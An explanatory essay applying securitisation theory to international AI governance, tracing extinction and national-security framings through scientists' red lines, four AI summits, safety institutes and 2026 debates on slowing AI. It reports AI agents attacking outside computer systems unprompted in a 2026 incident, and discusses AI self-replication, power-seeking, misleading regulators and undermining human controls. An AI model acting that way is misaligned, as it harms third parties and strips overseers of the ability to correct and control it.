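# How existential-risk and national-security framings shape international AI governance

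## What does it mean to treat AI as a security issue?

International AI governance is the collection of laws, agreements, institutions and informal understandings through which states, companies and scientists try to steer AI across borders. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. People involved in governance disagree about what kind of problem frontier AI poses. Some scientists describe it as a danger to human survival. Many officials describe it as a matter of national security and worry mainly about what a rival state might do with it. Others see a new industry that needs rules, as aviation and medicine did. Each of these is a framing, a way of describing an issue that selects what is at stake, what threatens it and what people should do about it.

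People can agree on every technical fact about an AI model and still want different policies, because they see it as a different kind of problem. For example, if a model could break into well-defended computer networks without human help, a scientist may call it a danger to humanity, because nobody could be sure of stopping the model or the people using it once copies had spread. The scientist would want governments to agree on joint limits. A defence minister may call it a weapon that a rival state could obtain, and want export controls and secrecy. A consumer regulator may call it a risky product, and want it tested before release and the developer to pay for any damage.

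In international relations, securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security matter that warrants measures outside ordinary politics. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gave the standard account of this process, and their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. Calling an issue securitised describes how people treat it and does not imply that the danger is imaginary.

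### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and loss of control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a broader term for the risk of very large-scale harm, whether or not it threatens humanity's survival. If the network-breaking model cut off electricity to several countries for a month, many people would die, but the catastrophe would not be existential.

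Usage varies, though. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of technical research, counts the collapse of modern civilisation as existential, and so does the political scientist Nathan Sears in *Existential security* (2020). A civilisation might collapse and later recover, so this looser definition includes events that the stricter one excludes. The choice of definition matters politically because a speaker who calls something existential is usually asking for it to take priority over everything else.

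Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term does not specify how much harm follows. A model that copied itself onto computers its developers could not reach would be out of control even if it then did nothing. An existential risk from AI does not require open conflict between people and machines either. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* also lists indirect routes, such as uncontrolled systems that use up resources.

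### From a speech to a security issue

The theory grew out of Wæver's complaint about how colleagues used the word "security". They assumed that a threat exists before anyone talks about it, and that more security is always better. Wæver questioned both assumptions in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). He borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. In the same way, Wæver argued, an official who calls a development a security problem "thereby claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

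According to Wæver, this special right comes from the state's need to survive. If a state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, every other question it faces becomes irrelevant, so threats to its survival have to come first. He also saw that people in power can abuse this reasoning by calling an issue a security problem in order to gain control over it.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde turned the idea into a sequence, which Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter, set out step by step. Suppose that the defence minister goes to parliament about the network-breaking model:

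1. The minister is the securitising actor, the person or body that declares something to be under threat.
2. The state is the referent object, the thing that the minister presents as threatened and in need of protection.
3. The model in a rival's hands is the threat. (Some writers call this the "referent subject", which is easy to confuse with the referent object.)
4. Parliament is the audience, whose agreement the minister needs.
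5. The extraordinary measures are whatever the minister wants that normal procedure would not allow, such as classifying the research and banning foreign sales without a public hearing.

The speech by itself is only a securitising move. Securitisation follows if parliament accepts both the threat and the measures, and parliament may refuse.

The 1998 book, as quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), also places issues on a spectrum with three positions. A non-political issue is one that governments and the public leave alone. A politicised issue is part of public policy, so officials make decisions about it, spend money on it and face open debate. A securitised issue has moved "beyond the established rules of the game". The AI model might pass through all three. At first, only its developers discuss it, then legislators hold hearings and draft a bill, and then the government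 invokes emergency powers.

Desecuritisation is the return of an issue from security treatment to ordinary politics. The Copenhagen School generally preferred it to securitisation. Baele and Thomson report that Wæver thought securitisation tends to weaken democracy and feed security dilemmas, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and provoke it to respond. If one government keeps an AI model secret in a military laboratory, its neighbours cannot tell whether the laboratory is working on defence or attack, so they have a reason to build laboratories of their own.

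### Who has to agree, and whether anyone has to speak

If securitisation did not require an audience's acceptance, any alarmed speech would count as securitisation. This requirement lets researchers tell a successful move from a failed one and directs attention to conditions that help a move succeed, such as the speaker's standing and the setting. Baele and Thomson use the Covid-19 pandemic as an illustration. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron declared France "at war" with the virus and imposed drastic restrictions, while Sweden, facing the same virus, largely avoided such language and relied on softer norms of individual responsibility.

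This requirement is fairly hard to meet in the case of AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese policy, treats stories about existential risk from AI as securitising moves that attract attention, authority and regulatory resources. A well-known example is the statement, signed by AI experts and public figures, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories name humanity as the threatened object and claim priority for it. But they ask for no particular emergency measure, and their signatures give no government new powers, so under the 1998 definition the statement is at most a securitising move.

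The audience may also be abroad. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of American efforts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European firms and officials must decide whether to believe this, and those with commercial ties and good experience of the technology may not.

A rival group of scholars thinks that focusing on speeches misses much of what happens. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews their work. Didier Bigo studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. He argued that, through their daily routines, these professionals had drawn migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking into a single field and handled them all as security problems, leaving less room for other ways of seeing them. Thierry Balzacq similarly argued that once officials could link the European Union's shared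 databases, some of the people who ran them took on the outlook of security professionals. Tugba Basaran found that airport waiting zones, which look like exceptional spaces, often rest on ordinary laws.

On this view, the network-breaking model could become a security issue without any minister giving a speech. An export-licensing office might add the model to a list, the developer might start requiring security clearances, and an intelligence agency might join the testing committee. After a year or two, the people who know most about the model would all work in security, and no one would be left to argue for other ways of handling it.

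This correction is important for students of AI policy because much of that policy consists of licences, procurement rules and technical tests. Researchers who study practices no longer need to find an audience and prove that it agreed, but they lose the clearest test of whether securitisation has succeeded. If ordinary laws and routines can securitise an issue, it becomes harder to say which ones do not. Many scholars now combine the two approaches, which seems sensible here because researchers can learn what officials want an audience to accept from their speeches and then examine institutions to see what has changed.

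### When the referent object is humanity

In 1995 Wæver doubted that anything larger than a state could be the object of security in the full sense. He wrote that the concept refers to the state, and that "security" beyond it had no literature or tradition of its own. By 2009 his position had moved. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, noted that the theory had concentrated on a middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups face one another. They wrote that this level is active because such groups can easily present each other as threats, and because a speaker who appeals on behalf of the whole international system has trouble finding an audience.

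They introduced macrosecuritisation to describe securitisation above the middle level. Its referent object is larger than a state, such as humanity, and it can organise many smaller security issues around one central danger. In national securitisation, the referent object is a state and the threat usually comes from a rival. If governments came to accept that network-breaking models endangered everyone, one country's worry about its banks and another's about its power stations would become parts of a single problem, and each government could justify its own measures as a contribution to solving it.

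The two kinds of securitisation can exist together, but *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of how American institutions talk about AI, warns that competition between states can undermine the coordination that a global danger demands. Sears lists mutual restraint among the means of protecting humanity, and restraint generally requires each side to show the other what it has trained, what the system can do and where the copies are. National secrecy rules forbid these disclosures. A government that has classified the network-breaking model as a weapon has therefore made it harder to join an agreement that limits such models, even if its leaders sincerely believe that the model endangers everyone. Sears later developed a theory of why states so often fail to act on threats to humanity, which centres on whether the great powers are in consensus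 or rivalry, according to an abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Choosing a referent object does not settle how directly the danger is expected to cause harm. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separated the direct causes of harm from the conditions that make harm possible. He had climate change in mind, where no enemy is attacking and no single act of defence would end the problem. In his formulation, quoted by Morsut and Engen (2023) in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, securitisation involves a plan to defend something valued against a threat, whereas riskification is "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm".

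An official who describes an AI model that can break into computer networks as a threat says that a named rival will use it against the power grid, and that the state must stop the rival. If the official describes the model as a risk, the argument is that power companies run old software, developers rarely test for this ability and nobody is watching for intrusions, so sooner or later somebody will do damage. The remedy is then to change those conditions, which is work with no obvious end.

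*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) compares threat, risk and ordinary politics for climate policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted this comparison for their study of AI. The table follows their version and adds the network-breaking model as an example.

| | Threat-based securitisation | Risk-based securitisation | Ordinary politics |
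|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something threatens direct harm to the referent object and puts its survival in question | Certain conditions could lead to harm | The issue is one that people can measure, adjust and manage |
| Political aim | Defend the referent object against an outside threat | Improve governance and make the referent object more resilient | Get the most benefit, through trade-offs with other goods |
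| Measures justified | Exceptional ones, including secrecy and action without the usual constraints | Precautionary ones, including safety margins | Compromises with other goods |
| The network-breaking model | Classify it, ban its export and act against rivals who have it | Test every frontier model for this ability, hold back release until defences improve | Let legislators weigh the damage against the benefits, and make developers liable |

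Of the scientist, the minister and the regulator, only the minister fits neatly into one column, with language that is plainly threat-based. The scientist's language could be threat-based or risk-based, depending on whether the scientist demands an emergency halt or asks for thresholds and monitoring that last for decades. The regulator falls between risk-based securitisation and ordinary politics, because compulsory tests with a wide safety margin are precautionary, while liability law is a routine way to settle who bears a cost. It therefore helps to ask separately who or what a policy document presents as being in danger, and whether its language is about threats, risks or trade-offs.

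*Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023) shows how researchers can answer the second question. Its signs of a threat framing include words such as "urgent", "survival" and "emergency", a leading role for soldiers and police, and money from defence budgets. Signs of a risk framing include words such as "probability", "resilience" and "precaution", a leading role for risk scientists and insurers, and tools such as risk models. The paper applied this scheme to 19 Dutch policy documents and seven interviews. It found signs of risk-based treatment for water-related issues but not for heat and drought, although the same climate adaptation policy covers them all. A government's AI policy could easily be just as uneven, framing network intrusion one way and biased hiring software another.

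Scholars disagree about whether the middle column is securitisation at all. Corry regarded the politics of risk as a separate process that runs alongside it. Mees and Surian place risk and threat on one continuum, with risk as the milder form, and the term "risk-based securitisation" follows their usage. In practice, it can also be hard to tell from a measure alone whether the language of risk or of threat produced it. Morsut and Engen cite pandemic lockdowns as precautionary, risk-based measures, while Baele and Thomson cite them as extraordinary measures in a textbook case of securitisation. Both readings are defensible, since leaders spoke of war while health agencies spoke of infection rates.

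The language of risk is not always gentler than the language of security. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, studied climate adaptation in four European cities and found that treating it as a risk depoliticized it. Technical experts made choices far from public view, and wider questions about society were left out. They warn that portraying danger as constant and everyday can justify broad controls on a population. Rules for the network-breaking model could be depoliticized too if a small group of testers decided, without public debate, how much danger everyone else should accept.

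### Objections and replies

The most persistent criticism is that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made the audience's acceptance essential but said little about who the audience is or how an observer would know that it had agreed. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka describe several attempts to fix this. Mark Salter divided the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. Other scholars look for the "enabling audience", whose agreement empowers somebody to act. Paul Roe separated moral support from formal support, using the example of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* proposes distinguishing audiences that the law designates from those that matter because political actors perceive them to matter.

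These repairs work well enough inside a state with known procedures. If a minister needs a vote to ban exports of the network-breaking model, the enabling audience is the legislature. They help much less with macrosecuritisation, because humanity has no parliament. Buzan and Wæver conceded in 2009 that the relevant audiences are very hard to identify. Anyone claiming that humanity is in danger has to persuade several governments separately, and each government answers to its own audience at home.

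Other critics object that the theory generalises from European experience. It assumes a line between normal and exceptional politics, and an audience that is free to refuse, and neither assumption holds everywhere. In the main exchange, as Baele and Thomson recount it, Claire Wilkinson, who studied Kyrgyzstan, argued that the theory treats European ideas of state and society as universal. Juha Vuori replied from research on China that it can apply to non-democratic systems if scholars adapt their notions of the audience and of extraordinary politics. Vuori also held that leaders everywhere use security language for the same purpose, to protect their legitimacy, but Wilkinson and Felix Ciută deny that security has any single logic. Vuori's claim that the theory can apply to non-democratic systems is easier to defend, because even a government that faces no free election has to persuade officials,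 party members, companies and soldiers to cooperate. Analysts need to identify the relevant audiences in each country.

A third complaint is that the theory offers little help in deciding whether a threat is real. Governments can securitise a lesser danger and neglect a greater one. *Emergency measures* (2024) compares how leading supporters of the "war on terror" treated terrorism and climate change. Climate change is the more fundamental threat to life, yet terrorism was prominent on their security agendas and climate change was marginal. Defenders answer that the theory was built to explain such mismatches, which it could not do if it assumed that security agendas follow the facts. Rita Floyd tried to fill the gap by proposing conditions under which securitisation would be morally right and by defining an objective existential threat. Floyd's definition, quoted in E-International Relations'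 *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security*, is a threat that endangers the survival of an actor or an order whether or not anyone has noticed it.

The defenders' answer is fair but limited, and it means that evidence about the danger has to come from elsewhere. Engineers can provide some of that evidence for the network-breaking model by testing whether it can break into a hardened network. A successful break-in would show that the minister and the scientist are both talking about a real capability, but they would still have to decide whether to keep the model from a rival or to limit it jointly with that rival.

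## How did the risk of human extinction reach the international agenda?

The case for limiting dangerous AI jointly with rivals reached a wide political audience in the spring of 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the one-sentence extinction statement, which placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities signed too, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

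The sentence was general enough for people with very different views about AI to sign. It listed AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics, for which governments already had treaties and international agencies, and this made AI a subject for diplomats. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that AI needed the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing nuclear risks. He did not say whether that meant a treaty, inspectors or more research, so politicians who took up the sentence could choose among them.

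Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament that September and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). The IPCC advises governments by reviewing research and has no power to limit emissions. In the same speech, EUbusiness reported, she said the Commission's "number one priority" was for AI to develop in a human-centric and transparent way. The warning thus became a reason in European policy to assess AI better, alongside an older concern with citizens' rights.

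### Western and Chinese scientists propose red lines

Scientists from both sides of the US-Chinese rivalry made the specific demands that the extinction statement lacked. In October 2023 Bengio and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants in such meetings do not officially represent their governments. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, likens this to "track II" diplomacy. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Oxford group wanted coordinated action to prevent uncontrolled development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity".

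The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, went much further. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
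- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

To enforce these lines, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that a model would not cross a line. Access to global markets would depend on whether a country's rules passed an international audit. Unlike the extinction statement, this securitising move included proposals for measures well beyond normal practice.

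The scientists intended their proposal for governments, and on the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. But expressing enthusiasm at a private meeting commits an official to very little, and neither China nor the United States wrote the proposed red lines into law.

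Later meetings tried to make the idea more practical. At Venice in September 2024, the scientists described AI safety as a "global public good", a benefit that every country shares whoever pays for it. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains that they proposed international institutions for emergencies because they thought dangers from advanced AI could emerge at any time. They also wanted research on how to verify what developers and states claim about safety. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on evidence that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls. Hinton also discussed the subject privately with Chinese officials, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

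By the London meeting in 2026, the emphasis had shifted towards misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants asked states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. They expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, which would endanger infrastructure and national security. They still mentioned loss of control, but as one of the later problems for which events in cybersecurity should serve as a warning.

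This was probably a sensible adjustment. Interior and defence ministries already have staff and budgets for cyberattacks, and the United States and China can more easily discuss a criminal group that threatens them both than a danger that either might accuse the other of creating. But much of what the London group asked for, such as protecting power grids and testing models, is work each state can do on its own, and the demand that rivals accept the same limits had become less prominent.

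### Four summits and what governments signed

Governments took up the subject at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Their interest later shifted, as the summits' titles show. The first was the AI Safety Summit, the third the AI Action Summit and the fourth the AI Impact Summit.

| Summit | What the main texts covered | Who signed | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
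| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, along with everyday risks | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | A testing agreement between companies and like-minded governments, and a mandate for a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion, and a list of severe risks from frontier models | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. China signed neither | Company commitments on risk thresholds, and a plan for a network of safety institutes |
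| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI, with safety as one aim among several | About 60 countries, including China and India. The United States and Britain declined | A foundation for AI in the public interest, and projects on AI's energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI, economic development, and secure and trusted systems | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI resources and useful applications |

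Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that the Bletchley agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Star Tribune, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". It uses "catastrophic", which every delegation could accept, and governments less interested in remote dangers could point to other passages. City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan* welcomed one such passage, which recognized risks in "domains of daily life", and connected these risks with lost jobs, bias and disinformation.

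China signed the declaration on the first day of the summit but did not attend the second, which Britain reserved for a small group of countries "with shared values". That day, like-minded governments and the companies agreed to test models before release. The later network of institutes followed the same pattern, in which the danger was recognised as common to everyone but the practical work went to partners.

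The Seoul summit produced the most specific language of the series. Ministers described models that could evade human oversight, replicate themselves without approval or help people make chemical and biological weapons. They agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which the risk would be severe unless mitigated. Their list of capabilities overlaps heavily with the red lines from Beijing two months earlier, but the ministers may not have borrowed from them, because companies and government testers were already studying similar capabilities. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told the summit that the high uncertainty and the stakes called for precaution and an urgent international consensus on red lines.

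Also at Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was formally a limit on development, but each company set its own thresholds, and no authority could punish a company for changing them.

China signed the Paris statement and the United States and Britain did not, but this doesn't show that Beijing cared more about catastrophic risk, because the text said little about it. The two refusals also had different explanations. According to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the Trump administration's message at Paris and other events was that global regulation was an attack on American companies, a theme of Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. The British government said that the statement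 lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A year later, all three governments could sign the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and did not call for any of them to restrain its developers.

Western governments had different priorities for AI governance. In 2023, Sunak's government concentrated on frontier models, while Vice President Kamala Harris called in a London speech for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks. France, as host of the 2025 summit, gave more attention to access, investment and sustainability. The EU regulated AI mainly as a product that could injure people or violate their rights. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses and places strict duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants.

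### Institutes, reports and missing limits

Britain founded the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their dangers, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own in the same week. In November 2024, an international network of institutes launched with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China remained outside the network, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that China's own counterpart gives other countries a possible partner for work on shared catastrophic risks.

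The Bletchley governments also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, the nearest equivalent to the panel that von der Leyen had requested. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore have a common account of the evidence, which they lacked in 2023, although they are free to ignore it.

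The Bletchley summit did not aim to set binding limits. Sunak said there, according to Heren's *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'*, that "binding requirements will likely be necessary", but he wanted evidence from testing first. Labour won the 2024 election after promising in its manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In December 2025, a LabourList contributor complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that the government had still not introduced a bill.

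The EU came closest. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, or face fines. But the Act does not limit how capable a model may become, and it does not bind developers outside the European market.

Assessment advanced further than limits because a government can open a testing institute without anyone's permission and loses nothing if its rivals do not. A limit on development puts a country at a disadvantage unless its rivals observe it too. Anthropic made a similar point in a report on self-improving AI, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* discusses. The company wrote that a meaningful pause would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able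 to check that the others had stopped. None of the summits created a way to do that.

### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

Three days after the Paris summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would prioritise serious risks with security implications, such as AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would form a team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on criminal misuse, and work more closely with defence scientists.

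Kyle presented this as a sharper focus and said that the institute's work would not change. He was partly right, since the institute kept studying loss of control, and its advice on that subject became important in 2026. But its focus had moved towards protecting the British state and its citizens, and no longer covered some harms that the Bletchley governments had listed. DSIT, the ministry that runs the institute, later described it in similar terms. *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, DSIT's summary of a speech by Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, presents the institute as an example of a government ready to act quickly on AI in the interest of prosperity and national security.

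American officials dropped "safety" from their institute's name a few months after Britain did. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since September 2026. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. In December 2025, the international network also replaced "safety" in its name with measurement and evaluation.

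In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) blamed the earlier language's loss of ground on some of the people who had used it. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices became prominent during the peak of concern in 2023 and 2024, and that their quasi-religious language and demands for extreme action unsupported by the evidence made a backlash inevitable. He may be partly right, but he heads an AI company, and other changes gave politicians reasons to talk about rivals even if they had never heard a sensationalist warning. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, shook financial markets and made governments think harder about competition.

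### The danger returns as loss of control

An accident in the summer of 2026 did much to bring the theme back. A group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach forced OpenAI to pause training, and Altman later said that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

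Scientists and employees were making public appeals at about the same time. In July, Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), which opens by describing humanity as being at "a defining moment in its history". Later that month, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This request was more modest than a demand for an immediate slowdown, and senior executives could sign it.

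In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be catastrophic rather than existential, although he expected the possible damage to grow with the technology.

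Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so extra time would have been of little use. By 2026, he argued, an additional year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
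2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and each side can verify compliance.

As a condition of the plan, Amodei wanted "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, because a large lead would give democracies room to slow down. He therefore supported restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends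 on US-China cooperation* (2026), that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

The argument is coherent from an American point of view, since a country with a rival close behind will find it harder to slow down. To Beijing it looks like a request to help with safety while accepting a permanent disadvantage. The slowdown is meant to protect humanity, but the chip controls are meant to protect the democracies, which makes it harder to persuade China to accept the slowdown. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering". The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, makes the related objection that risks on the scale he describes require governance beyond a single coalition, and proposes a verification process under the United Nations.

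In the United States, President Trump dismissed the warnings, while some members of Congress began drafting bills. Other critics objected to the source of the warnings. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making the risks worse but opposed letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. A company's commercial interest does not make its warnings false, but it is a good reason for legislators to decide the pace of development themselves.

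Amodei moved closer to that position in a second essay on 30 November 2026. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he proposed that US law require outside testing and audits, and let authorities block the training or release of models that pose unacceptable risks. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic began testing a 14-day version of this rule on itself and postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the standards Anthropic hopes others will copy are still "woefully inadequate".

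On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that the limits would rise over time and that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Their proposal would cap the level that models reach, whereas Amodei's waiting period would slow the steps between models. They also used the national framing, writing that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their own security.

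Andy Burnham, who had become Britain's prime minister in July, told a parliamentary committee the same day that the world was approaching a "tipping point". He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which ministers had renamed to emphasise national security and which was now their main source of evidence for a danger extending well beyond Britain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

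Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
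- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build its successor. They are closer to the testing and disclosure that governments have pursued since Bletchley than to the limits that Amodei, Altman and Brockman described. Burnham also cited a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he said had involved AI. This gave voters a familiar example of harm, but it is little evidence of whether people could lose control of a much more capable system.

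The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The G20 cannot enforce what its members sign. It works by consensus, so the United States or China, both members, could block the compact or insist on a weaker text.

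## How did national security come to shape American AI policy?

American institutions were discussing AI as a contest with China well before the first safety summit. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, did so in 2019. By contrast, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order dealt mainly with risks that government departments could manage. Donald Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, and his administration argued that safety rules would help China. By the end of 2026, the administration had restricted foreign access to rented computing power and, for almost three weeks, to two commercial AI models.

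### How American institutions talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how much of this talk is about threats and how much is about risks. They collected 25 official documents and public statements from US government bodies, American scientific organisations and experts, and the press, represented by CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 labels, or codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "militarisation". They took the first codes from securitisation theory and added others after an initial reading. They used the text-analysis program Atlas.ti to count how often each code appeared and to see which codes appeared together.

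"Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times, "militarisation" 575 times and "regulation" 457 times. Regulation appeared together with risk 66 times but with an adversary only once, so people who wrote about rules hardly ever had an enemy in mind. Militarisation appeared with an adversary 18 times and with risk 27 times, so the vocabularies of national security and risk do mix.

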